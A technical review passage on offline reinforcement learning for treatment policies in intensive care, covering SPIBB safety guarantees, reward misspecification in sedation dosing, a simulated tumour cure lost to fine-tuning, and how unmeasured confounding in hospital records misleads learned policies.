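The required closeness to clinicians can also vary with the amount of data. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) lets a policy depart from its baseline, here the clinician policy, only where there are enough data. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues took the counting rule in their ECMO system from SPIBB. Under this rule, the policy may favour a treatment in a state only if the data contain at least N records of that treatment there.

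This makes a proof possible because records can be misleading in only a limited way about a treatment that appears many times. Where a treatment is rare, the policy gives it exactly as often as clinicians do, so it can't exploit a lucky result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true value is no more than ζ below the clinicians', where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √[(2/N) × log(2SA2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

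S is the number of states, A is the number of treatments, and V_max is the largest possible value. The estimated gain is how much the policy improves on clinicians in a model built from the records.

The theorem needs a very large amount of data to give a useful guarantee. With 750 patient states, 25 treatments, a survival score from 0 to 100, γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.05, bringing the first part of ζ down to 5 points would require an N of about 68 billion records for each treatment in each state where the policy may depart from clinicians. If the horizon were 18 steps instead of the 100 implied by γ, N would still have to be about 2 billion. A cohort of 21,000 patients with 20 decisions each would supply an average of 22 records per combination of state and treatment. At the small thresholds researchers use, the theorem places no limit on the loss, because the first part of ζ is over 400,000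 points on a 100-point scale when N is 10.

The practical case for SPIBB therefore depends on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets for a five-by-five grid puzzle, trained policies on them 100,000 times, and measured both the overall average and the average of the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions only once or twice. SPIBB's worst results matched or beat the baseline, except that they fell slightly below it when the threshold was low and the dataset contained only ten runs. In a simulated helicopter task, a neural-network version improved the average at any threshold from 1 upwards but needed a threshold of at least 8 to improve the worst 10% of results.

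Another variant is allowed to reduce the probability of a rare action if the action's estimated value is poor. It has no safety theorem, but it was safer in most of the experiments than the version that has one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced a further version, Soft-SPIBB, which allows small changes to the probabilities of rare actions and limits those changes according to how uncertain the estimates are.

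Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues build SPIBB's caution into their system but offer no theorem of their own. The proof of SPIBB's guarantee doesn't carry over, because they estimate Q-values by regression on continuous measurements and use the clusters of patient states only for counting.

### Separate limits for separate outcomes

If a designer combines survival and kidney injury into one score, a large estimated gain in survival can hide an increase in injuries. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) gives each outcome its own reward and limit. The user still chooses weights for the total, but in every state the policy's average estimated advantage over clinicians must be at least zero for each outcome. A further limit, ε, restricts departures from clinicians, counting departures more heavily where the data are uncertain.

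With probability at least 1 − δ, no outcome in any state is then more than εV_max/(1 − γ) worse than under clinicians. This guarantee does not remove the data problem. In the sepsis test, survival scores 100 and death scores −100, with γ set to 0.99. An ε of 0.01 would therefore allow a loss of 100, equivalent to 50 more deaths per 100 patients if discounting is ignored.

The test used MIMIC-III records of 20,954 patients, sorted into 750 states. One reward was for survival, and the other imposed a penalty of 10 whenever a policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in that state.

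| Policy | Estimated survival return (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival reward only, no limits | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival reward only, separate limits | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, no limits | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, separate limits | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When the user's weights ignored rare treatments, the separate limits kept the penalty at the clinicians' level instead of letting it double, but they also removed nearly all of the estimated survival gain. With equal weights, the limits changed almost nothing. Satija and colleagues describe equal weights as an unusually fortunate choice, and such choices were hard to find in their simulations.

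The policies also differed in how aggressively they treated. In 722 of the 750 states, the clinicians' most common choice was no vasopressor. The policy trained only on survival recommended one in 562 of those states, often at a high dose. The policy with equal weights and separate limits recommended one in 93 of them.

The penalty on rare treatments still measures closeness to clinicians, not harm, although the same method could limit an explicit measure of harm. Satija and colleagues warn against taking the off-policy evaluation results as a sign that the policies are ready for intensive care.

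### What each result assumes

| Assumption | Coupling bound | Performance-difference identity | SPIBB and its multi-objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is complete | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the number of states is finite |
| The reward is correct | No | Yes, if value is to mean benefit | Yes, for every outcome covered |
| The clinician policy is known | Yes, to find *d* | Yes, to find the advantages | Yes, or a good estimate |
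| Practice and patients stay the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There are enough data | To estimate *d* in every state | To estimate the advantages | For every treatment the policy may favour |

The coupling bound's one strength here is that it applies to any outcome, including complications left out of the reward, because the policy can't harm a patient whose treatment it never changes. SPIBB's guarantee covers only the outcomes its designer included in the reward.

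A complete state has to contain everything that affects both the patient's course and the clinicians' choice, which is difficult because clinicians often have reasons that the chart doesn't record. Sorting patients into 750 groups discards more information. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the groups behaving like true states, and Sun and Tang make a similar assumption about their neural-network summary of the patient's history.

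Satija and colleagues assume a single known clinician policy, but researchers also have to estimate that policy. They note that later work extended the SPIBB bounds to an estimated baseline. This helps, but the estimate is least reliable in the rare states where protection matters most.

Clinical practice also changes. Even a perfect guarantee based on MIMIC-III would only compare a policy with the doctors at one hospital when the records were made. If care has improved since then, a policy could match the old standard and still be worse than current care.

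All these guarantees are about averages. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have an uncommon condition. A policy that saved 30 of the other 990 but caused all 10 to die would reduce deaths by 20, and would satisfy any guarantee that compared only overall mortality. The multi-objective version is stricter because its limit applies in every state, but this protects the 10 patients only if their condition is a separate state. The probability 1 − δ also refers to the guarantee, not to individual patients. If δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the records were misleading enough for the guarantee to fail, but this doesn't mean that a particular patient has a 95% chance of avoiding harm.

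## Can a policy stay close to clinicians and still do harm?

A policy can stay close to clinicians' actions and still do harm. A clinician term limits how far the actor moves from the recorded doses, but the critic's scores determine the direction, and those scores depend on a reward that a designer chose. If the reward omits something important, or the critic ranks treatments wrongly, the changes that the term allows can make care worse. Two studies from 2026 illustrate these failures, one with a questionable reward and the other with an unreliable critic.

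### Two sedation policies with different rewards

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies to set hourly doses for pain relief and sedation in intensive care. They used MIMIC-IV records of 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults and kept a fifth of the stays for testing. Each policy proposes doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as midazolam) and dexmedetomidine, another sedative. The largest earlier study of sedation they found had 6,843 stays, and none of the earlier studies had included survival in the reward.

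Both policies used the TD3+BC objective, with α at 2.0. Only the reward differed. In each hour of a stay lasting T hours, it was

r = −w₁ × pain score / (T × highest possible score) − w₂ × death

The death term is 0 until the last hour, when it becomes 1 if the patient died in the hospital or within 30 days of discharge. The weight w₂ was 0 for the pain-only policy and ten times w₁ for the pain-and-mortality policy.

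With the pain-only reward, the total is 0 for a patient who reports no pain and recovers, and also for one who reports no pain and then dies. This is reward misspecification, meaning the reward captures only part of what its designers want. A critic trained on this reward won't learn to score a dangerous dose lower unless the danger also shows up as reported pain.

The tenfold weight on death is weaker than it looks, because the critic discounts future rewards by 1% per hour. From the first hour of a ten-day stay, with w₁ at 1, a death at the end lowers the discounted return by about 0.9 points and ten days of the worst possible pain lower it by about 0.38, so death counts for about 2.4 times as much.

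### What a high agreement score can hide

On average, both policies agreed closely with the clinicians. Romero-Hernández and Camara measured agreement for each stay as

1 − the average of |clinician's dose − policy's dose| / largest recorded dose

The agreement measure averages over all four drugs and every hour, and it scales each dose difference by the highest dose of that drug that any test patient received. A policy can therefore score high despite a large relative error in one drug. Suppose the highest opioid dose is 100 mg an hour. Throughout a patient's stay, a clinician gives 10 mg an hour, the policy proposes 20 mg, and the other three drugs match exactly. The policy would double the patient's opioids, but its agreement would be 1 − 0.1/4 = 0.975.

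Neither policy was used to treat patients, so the researchers checked whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to those each policy recommended. They used rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

| | Pain-only policy | Pain-and-mortality policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with clinicians | High | High |
| Correlation of agreement with mortality | Positive | Negative |
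| Correlation of agreement with total pain | Negative | More strongly negative |
| Proposed treatment for patients with more illnesses | More aggressive, mainly opioids | Less opioid, steadier propofol |

Patients whose doctors dosed like either policy reported less pain. However, they died more often when the dosing resembled the pain-only policy and less often when it resembled the other policy. Propofol accounted for most of the association between dosing like the other policy and lower mortality.

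The policies differed most in patients with many other illnesses, who were a minority of the records, so the difference barely changes an average over all patients. If a policy scores 0.98 in nine patients out of ten and 0.80 in the tenth, its average is still 0.96. The clinician term has the same weakness during training because it is averaged over all recorded hours, most of them routine. An actor can keep the term small by copying ordinary care and still depart from clinicians' choices in the same direction in every complicated case.

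### Why the correlations don't show that one policy is safer

Agreement depends on the patient and the doctor as well as on the policy. The pain-only policy's doses resembled the treatment that patients with more illnesses typically receive, and those patients are more likely to die whatever dose they get. Agreement and mortality could therefore rise together even if the doses did no harm. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe their results as modest statistical associations, not causal relationships, and did not estimate what mortality either policy would have produced.

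The pain-and-mortality policy's lower opioid doses could be a mistake. Doctors often give opioids to dying patients for comfort, so a critic that penalises deaths may wrongly score opioids as harmful. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in sepsis, where an actor proposed small vasopressor doses for the sickest patients. A policy that withheld opioids from patients in comfort care would leave them in pain without saving their lives. The sedation study does not describe handling these patients separately.

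*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested how much a reward based on outcomes can mislead, using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. A policy trained with conservative Q-learning appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, on a scale where one point of disability is worth 0.167. The apparent improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

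Rhee then trained models to predict disability and deterioration from the patients' condition before treatment, and rewarded only the part of each outcome that the models had not predicted. The apparent gain fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The policy had also seemed to offer larger gains in hospitals whose doctors agreed with it less, but with the adjusted reward this correlation across the 20 hospitals went from −0.495 to −0.026.

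In principle, subtracting a prediction made before treatment shouldn't change the comparison, because the policy and the doctors start with the same patients and lose the same amount. The fall therefore suggests that the original estimate had counted differences in severity as a benefit of the policy. The test is imperfect because the adjusted reward also drops a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. Rhee also estimates that the adjustment could remove up to 27% of a real treatment benefit. Still, the sedation study's mortality penalty is open to the same problem, and the link it found between agreement and lower mortality has not been tested comparably.

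It isn't clear that removing mortality from the reward would help. *medR* (2026) argues that training on deaths can produce "superstitious learning", because survival often doesn't reflect the quality of care. It rewards short-term physiological improvement instead and uses mortality only to evaluate the resulting policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara warn that a policy may improve a short-term signal, such as blood pressure, while harming the patient. Either reward can mislead the critic, and a term that keeps the policy close to clinicians' actions doesn't indicate which reward is right.

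### When a small change in dose adds up

In a simulator, researchers can measure the harm directly. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, while a separate score measured the patients' health. The researchers penalised departures from a reasonable base policy. This base policy corresponds to the clinicians in hospital records.

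| Training | Health score, in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Cost-focused reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Cost-focused reward, best penalty on differences in dosing | −73.4 |
| Cost-focused reward, best penalty on differences in doses and patient states | −47.6 |
| Reward based on health | −43.4 |

The dosing penalty prevented a disaster, but even at its best weight it gave no improvement over the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also show a policy whose insulin doses stayed close to the base policy's but tended to be slightly smaller. The small shortfalls accumulated, and its patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

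A policy can stay close to clinicians' actions and still do harm, and this has been proved for almost any penalty on differences between two policies' action probabilities. For each such penalty, there is a case in which a policy improves the penalised training score but does worse on the true goal. In the case used in the proof, the policy doubles a small chance of entering a bad state that it can never leave. Suppose clinicians' actions lead a patient into that state in 1% of hours and the policy's actions do so in 2%. The two are almost identical in any one hour, but after 70 hours about 50% of the clinicians' patients have entered the bad state, compared with 76% of the policy's.

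A penalty on the patient states a policy reaches worked much better, but calculating that penalty required running the policy in the simulator. Hospital records don't contain the states that an untried policy would produce. The approach can fail even with a simulator. In several small grid puzzles, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a penalty weight that would rank a truly better policy above both the safe starting policy and one that exploited a flawed reward, but in many cases no such weight existed.

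### A simulated cure that fine-tuning destroyed

The reward in the second 2026 study strongly favoured the right outcome. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, simulated a tumour made up of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. These compete for space, so killing the sensitive cells too early lets the resistant ones take over. The drug is also toxic, and giving the maximum dose every day failed in all 30 test runs.

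The researchers built a near-optimal controller, the teacher, in three phases:

1. Give no drug until competition has reduced the resistant cells to fewer than 100,000.
2. Give the full dose for as long as toxicity stays below its limit.
3. Hold a maintenance dose of 0.25, where 1 is the full dose, and return to the full dose if the tumour starts to regrow.

A cure required the tumour to stay below 5% of the largest size its surroundings could support, with resistant cells in the minority, for 200 consecutive days. The usual test in such studies requires only five days, so a policy can pass it by shrinking the tumour briefly.

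Behaviour cloning on 500 of the teacher's treatment courses produced an actor that cured all 30 test cases. Dimitrov and Spigler then trained it further with soft actor-critic, a general-purpose algorithm that rewards varied actions. This training was online, so the actor could try doses on the simulated tumour. The cure rate fell to 0% within 1,000 training steps and was still 0% after 30,000.

They tried several remedies. Changing the reward for varied actions made no difference at any of five settings, and TD3, which has no such reward, failed in the same way. They also added an imitation penalty,

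β × (actor's dose − cloned actor's dose)²

with β at 0.1, 1 and 10. The cure rate fell to 0% each time. With random variation in the dose the tumour received, the cloned actor began with a cure rate of only 40%, and fine-tuning reduced that to 0% as well.

The fine-tuned policy gave a low dose from the first day and kept the tumour stable at about 30% of its maximum size for all 700 days. This resembles adaptive therapy, a treatment strategy that tries to control a cancer without eliminating it. Some patients might reasonably choose control over an attempt at a cure, but the cloned actor could already cure the tumour without exceeding the toxicity limit.

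### How a wrong ranking overrides the demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains the actor but not the critic, so when fine-tuning begins, the actor can already choose doses that cure the tumour, while the critic still has to learn the value of each dose. If the critic wrongly assigns a higher value to a lower dose, only the imitation penalty keeps the actor from shifting towards it.

A squared penalty does little to discourage a policy from departing slightly from clinicians' doses, because the square of a small difference is tiny. In this model, small departures are enough to prevent a cure. A steady dose of 0.25 keeps the tumour at 4% to 5% of its maximum size, just below the threshold for a cure. The model's equations imply that each reduction of 0.01 in the dose adds more than three percentage points, so a steady dose of 0.24 would leave the tumour at about 8%. The dose can't be raised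 much either, since a steady dose above about 0.28 would eventually exceed the toxicity limit.

With β at 10, the penalty for lowering the dose from 0.25 to 0.24 is 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 points. The actor lowers the dose that far if the critic's score falls by just 0.2 points per unit of dose, by the formula for distance penalties given earlier. Agreement for the maintenance phase would be 0.99 on Romero-Hernández and Camara's measure, but the patient would no longer meet the definition of a cure.

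Once the actor has changed, its new experience comes from treatment courses that don't end in a cure. The critic then learns mostly from those courses, which can reinforce the actor's change. Dimitrov and Spigler used the critic from one failed run to score the teacher's dose and the failed policy's dose at each point along the teacher's successful course. The critic scored the failed policy's dose higher in 96% of states. The average gap was 1.26 points over the whole course and 1.83 in the maintenance phase, where the exact dose matters most. From ten other starting conditions, the critic scored the failed policy's dose higher in 94.8% of states.

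This is strong evidence that the final critic would not guide an actor back to the cure, but weaker evidence about what caused the collapse. A Q-value measures the value of giving one dose and then following the current policy, and after the collapse that policy never cured anyone. One correct dose followed by 700 days of the wrong treatment may well be worth less than the wrong treatment throughout. The critic's ranking could therefore be accurate for the policy it was scoring and still be wrong about the best treatment available. To find out whether a misranking started the collapse, the researchers would have to examine the critic during the first 1,000 steps. They accept that their evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

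### How far the tumour result applies to hospital systems

The imitation penalty failed at every strength tried, but those strengths were modest. Dimitrov and Spigler say that at β = 10 the penalty was about as large as the rewards for single steps, whereas the bonus for a cure was 10,000. If doses run from 0 to 1, the penalty at that strength can never exceed 10 points, while a critic error of just 1% of the cure bonus is 100 points. TD3+BC reduces this kind of imbalance by rescaling the critic's scores, but the tumour study describes no such rescaling. Pilot runs with rescaled rewards also collapsed, but that answers the concern about a weak penalty only if those runs included the imitation penalty.

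A large enough β would have preserved the cure by keeping the actor a clone of the teacher. That would have been the best choice in this simulation, because the teacher left almost nothing to improve. Clinicians leave more room for improvement, and a large β would make the actor keep their poor habits along with their good ones.

Online training should help a critic, because bad doses produce visible results, but it also allows the actor's failures to replace the teacher's examples in the training data. By contrast, a fixed set of hospital records always keeps its successful courses of treatment. It is unknown whether an offline actor with a clinician term would have kept the cure.

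Experiments with simulated robots suggest that the collapse is common but not inevitable. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) started from near-optimal policies, and each method they first tested made the policy worse in at least one of two tasks. In their other tests, soft actor-critic usually recovered with more training. More cautious methods largely prevented the drop but improved slowly.

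In *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified an untrained critic as a cause of such losses. They kept the actor fixed while the critic learned from new experience, then trained both. This worked much better than starting with an untrained critic. Adding an imitation term also removed the initial drop in performance, which it did not do in the tumour study, but it could limit later improvement. Dimitrov and Spigler did not try training the critic first, or newer methods designed for moving from recorded data to online training. They tested one tumour model with one set of parameters, and most settings had only three training runs.

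The cloned actor was sensitive to measurement errors even before fine-tuning. When the researchers added small random errors to the measurements, equivalent to about 12% in the cell counts, its cure rate dropped from 100% to 5%, while the teacher still cured every case. The clone had performed as well as the teacher on clean data, but that did not show it could cope with the slightly inaccurate measurements that are routine in a hospital.

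The fine-tuned policy might have seemed successful without the teacher for comparison. It kept the tumour stable for almost two years and left about a ninetieth as many resistant cells as a fixed schedule of five days on the drug and five days off. Dimitrov and Spigler recognised the failure because they knew that a cure was possible. Nobody has a near-optimal controller for sedation or sepsis, so developers must judge a policy against the care that clinicians gave.

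## What can treatment records not teach about safety?

Hospital records show what treatments clinicians gave and what happened to the patients afterwards, but they often leave out the reasons. A doctor may start a drug because a patient looks grey and confused, and nobody enters that in a form a program can use. If the reason also affects the patient's chance of survival, it is a confounder, which links the treatment to the outcome even where the treatment did not cause it.

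The methods described so far all assume that the recorded state has no such gaps. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, states that this assumption is rarely true. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the patient's appearance and the clinician's overall impression as examples of unrecorded cues in intensive care.

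### A helpful drug that looks deadly

Suppose 200 patients have identical records. Half of them are severely ill, which clinicians can see at the bedside but the record omits. A drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Clinicians give it to 90 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones. On average, this happens:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
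|---|---|---|
| Severe | 36 of 90 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 0.8 of 10 (8%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| All patients | 36.8 of 100 (36.8%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

The drug helps both groups, but a critic can learn only from the bottom row. If it scores survival from 0 to 100, it gives the drug 63.2 and no drug 86, so the actor learns to withhold the drug.

More data wouldn't help, because two hundred million patients would produce the same percentages. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, because the records would be the same if all the patients were alike and the drug really raised mortality from 14% to 36.8%. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that a treatment's effect generally can't be worked out from the recorded variables without further assumptions or information.

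This problem differs from extrapolation error, which affects treatments with few records. Here each option has 100 patients, so batch-constrained Q-learning would allow both at any threshold, the counting rule in the ECMO study would treat both as well supported, and the penalty in conservative Q-learning would favour neither. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction between gaps in the data, which caution about rare treatments addresses, and confounding, which needs a separate correction.

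### Why a perfect copy is less safe than the clinicians

Clinicians treated half of the patients who had this record, mostly those who benefit most from treatment. A model that copies the clinicians as closely as the record allows also treats half of these patients, but selects them at random.

| Policy | Actual deaths per 200 patients | Deaths estimated from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 48 | 73.6 |
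| Clinicians' own decisions | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Treat half at random | 54 | 50.8 |
| Treat nobody | 60 | 28 |

3.2 more patients die under the copy than under the clinicians, even though its treatment probabilities match theirs exactly. The total variation distance between them is 0, so the coupling bound would imply no change in mortality, but the bound fails because it requires a complete state. An evaluation based on the same records would not detect the extra deaths, and it would rank treating nobody as the best policy.

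A clinician term can't close this gap. If a policy treats a randomly chosen proportion p of these patients, the expected number of deaths is 60 − 12p. The critic pulls p towards 0 and the clinician term pulls it towards 0.5, so the expected number of deaths stays between 54 and 60 whatever weight the clinician term has. Matching the clinicians' 50.8 would take a p of about 0.77, but neither term pulls p above 0.5.

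Something similar probably happened with the imitation model that reduced treatment as lactate rose, because it could not reliably distinguish patients in comfort care from those doctors were still trying to save.

### How much could a hidden reason matter?

Sensitivity analysis replaces a single estimate with a range. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the clinicians' choices, then calculates the best and worst results compatible with the records and that limit. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, express the limit as an odds ratio, Γ. Two patients with the same record can differ in their odds of receiving one treatment rather than another by at most a factor of Γ, so setting Γ to 1 assumes that hidden factors had no influence.

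In the example, the odds of getting the drug are 9 to 1 for a severe patient and 1 to 9 for a mild one, so the true Γ is 81. Applying the definition to the 200 patients gives these ranges for mortality:

| Assumed Γ | Treat nobody | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% |
| 2 | 11% to 19% | 30% to 45% |
| 4 | 9% to 27% | 25% to 53% |
| 81 | 7% to 53% | 19% to 67% |
| True mortality | 30% | 24% |

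*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. That works only if Γ is large enough. At a Γ of 2, the ranges for the two policies are fairly narrow and don't overlap, but neither contains the true value. At 81, both ranges contain the true value but are too wide to show which policy is better. The right Γ can't be determined from the records, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who make the decisions.

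Repeated decisions make this much worse. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect and a hidden factor alone determines the outcome. With a Γ of 2, clinicians would treat about 59% of the patients who are going to do well and 41% of the others. After one decision, 59% of treated patients have a good outcome. After 18 decisions, 512 of every 513 patients who were treated every time have a good outcome, so an ineffective treatment looks almost perfect.

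They therefore developed a method for cases where hidden factors affect only one decision. In their sepsis simulation, that was the first decision, whether to give antibiotics on arrival, and Γ was 5. With their method, they could distinguish a policy that always started antibiotics from one that didn't for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, compared with only 1.75 using a simpler bound. Unrecorded illnesses plausibly matter most when a patient arrives. But assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision is much harder to defend for vasopressors, because a doctor who adjusts them over three days sees the patient each time. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates ranges for decisions that continue indefinitely, and demonstrates them on a small grid puzzle.

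A result can also pass a sensitivity check and still be spurious. Rhee calculated an E-value for the apparent gain in the Korean stroke registry, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the gain. The value was 18.37, which looks very robust, but the gain almost disappeared once Rhee adjusted the reward for prognosis. The E-value covers only factors missing from the record, and here the bias came from recorded severity, which had entered through the reward. For disability after one year, the apparent gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004 after the same adjustment.

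### Using what clinicians know

Another approach is to use a recorded proxy for the missing information. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* suggests using a patient's other illnesses as a proxy for frailty. However, a proxy has to be very accurate. Suppose a recorded sign correctly classifies 80% of the 200 patients as severe or mild. Among those marked severe, 39% die with the drug and 22% without. Among the rest, the figures are 30% and 11%. The drug still looks harmful in both groups, and it would even if the sign were right 95% of the time. More elaborate corrections are possible, but they need assumptions about how the proxy goes wrong.

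*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) penalises treatments whose estimated value depends heavily on factors that may be missing from the records. In a sepsis simulation, the policy that produced the training data used patients' diabetes status, but the data omitted it. The estimated uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment that the missing diagnosis confounded, and more data did not reduce this uncertainty. The penalised policy did better than ordinary offline learning and imitation, especially when confounding was strong. It is encouraging that the method found the affected treatment, but hospital records would be a harder test because they omit many unknown factors, whereas the simulation omitted only one, which was known.

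Clinicians can also keep making some of the decisions. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) trains a program to send some patients to human decision-makers and the rest to an algorithm. The program sorts patients by recorded features, so it can't pick out the severe patients in the example. It could still send all 200 to clinicians, which would result in 50.8 deaths instead of at least 54.

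*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) instead gives the policy the clinician's intended treatment as an extra input. This can reveal a lot about severity, because 90% of the patients whom clinicians want to treat are severe. Learning how to use this input is difficult because, in ordinary records, the intended treatment is also the one the patient received. The records therefore contain no examples of what happens when a policy overrules the clinician, and learning that requires other data or further assumptions.

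### Testing the sepsis records for hidden reasons

Statisticians have a partial test for confounding, which Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied to the standard sepsis problem in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*. The test estimates how likely each patient was to receive the treatments they got, and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. After weighting, groups that received different treatments should have similar vital signs and laboratory results. If they don't, either the model of clinicians' choices is wrong or something that influenced those choices is missing. Passing the test proves much less, since the 200 patients in the example would pass because their records are identical.

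The sepsis data, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps, did not meet the usual standard. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike only for the first two steps. Considering fluids alone reduced the treatments to five, and weighting then helped for the first four steps.

The test also stops working as treatment sequences get longer. There are 25 possible treatments at the first step, 15,625 sequences after three steps and 390,625 after four, far more than there are patients. Hardly any patients then share a sequence, and a few get enormous weights. Spear and colleagues showed that two common ways of controlling the weights, which had appeared to restore balance, cancel the weighting over long periods. They conclude that either these studies carry a high risk of bias or the test can't assess them, and that in both cases the studies can't be called statistically robust.

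### When practice is poor, or too uniform to learn from

Even if the records gave every reason for clinicians' decisions, a policy shaped by their actions would inherit their habits. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the recorded decisions were optimal, which may be untrue. The diabetes records from Singapore probably include decisions that weren't optimal, since doctors often left treatment unchanged despite high blood sugar.

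Records alone make it hard to tell whether doctors' usual practice is harmful. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* describes OVISS, which used reinforcement learning to study when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Starting earlier than in usual care was linked to 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, which suggests that doctors wait too long. But in the large trial of early and late thresholds, the odds of death were only about 5% lower with an early start, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial used its own thresholds and counted deaths within 28 days, so it didn't test exactly the same rule. Still, it gives much less reason to think that the usual timing causes many deaths.

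To learn which of two doses is better, a program needs similar patients who received different doses for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival. This can happen when two doctors have different habits, but not when a doctor chooses the dose according to how ill the patient looks.

In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested whether sepsis records contain enough useful variation. They used hourly data on 33,779 patients and trained models to predict how three measures of severity would change over the next 6, 12 and 18 hours. Models that learned from the fluids and vasopressors clinicians gave in that period were about as accurate as models that didn't. Shuffling the doses between patients, or setting them all to zero, also made little difference to accuracy.

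A model trained to predict clinicians' doses did so poorly, particularly for fluids, which suggests that clinicians weren't following a formula. Doses varied, but the differences had no measurable effect on what happened next. Several doses may work about equally well for a given patient. The models may also have failed to use the dose information, or confounding may have hidden an effect, since sicker patients tend to get more treatment. Whichever explanation is right, a critic that confidently ranks 25 combinations on similar data is relying on differences that these models could not detect.

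A policy can also learn little from treatment records when the doctors' care is already good. In Rhee's stroke data, more than 80% of the patients with an irregular heartbeat received the recommended blood thinners. Rhee gives this as one reason why the learned policy had so little room to improve on the doctors.

### Rare emergencies

Treatment records are least informative about rare events, which include many of the worst events in medicine. Suppose a treatment causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000, and 200 patients in the records received it. There is an 82% chance that none of them had the reaction. In that case, the records would still be compatible with a reaction rate as high as about 1.5%. A policy trained on these records that gave the treatment to 10,000 patients would cause about ten deaths from the reaction, even though its training data contained none.

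Q-learning may also recommend dangerous doses for very sick patients. Jeter and colleagues (2019), cited by Park and colleagues, suggest that this happens because so many of these patients die that the usual treatments score consistently low, and a rare treatment with a few lucky survivors easily outscores them. The critic is thus most prone to error about the patients for whom a mistake is most serious. A support constraint can exclude the rare treatment, but it provides no guidance for emergencies that clinicians seldom faced.

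### Other hospitals and other years

The same drug can look helpful in one hospital's records and harmful in another's. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of 200 patients but gives the drug to half of them regardless of severity, perhaps because supplies are short. If 24% of its treated patients die and 30% of its untreated ones, a critic would correctly learn to give the drug. When the two hospitals' records are combined, the death rate is 30.4% with the drug and 22% without it, so the drug looks harmful again.

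In Rhee's data from 20 large stroke centres, prescriptions at discharge varied substantially between centres for the same type of stroke. Park and colleagues point to the opposite limitation in MIMIC, which covers one well-resourced Boston hospital whose clinicians probably follow guidelines fairly consistently. A policy that stays close to their decisions may differ greatly from practice in a smaller hospital with different staff and equipment.

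Clinical practice also changes, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that this can make a model less accurate over time. Rhee limited the main analysis to patients admitted after 2018, about a third of the 129,033 in the registry, because new national guidelines had standardised treatment that year. This makes the comparison more relevant to current care but leaves fewer examples of rare cases.

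### Training on the future

The order of events in a dataset can also mislead a policy. One error, described by Shengpu Tang and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, is to pair a treatment with a summary of the patient's condition that is complete only after the treatment.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 from 8:00 to 9:00, when a doctor starts a vasopressor. The pressure then stays at 75 until noon, so the four-hour average is 70. The dataset pairs the vasopressor with that average, as if the doctor had treated a pressure of 70. A policy can learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it. It may also fail to give it at 55, because averaging removed the low readings that prompted treatment. The average also includes readings taken after 9:00, so the policy has learned to rely on information that won't be available at the bedside when it has to decide.

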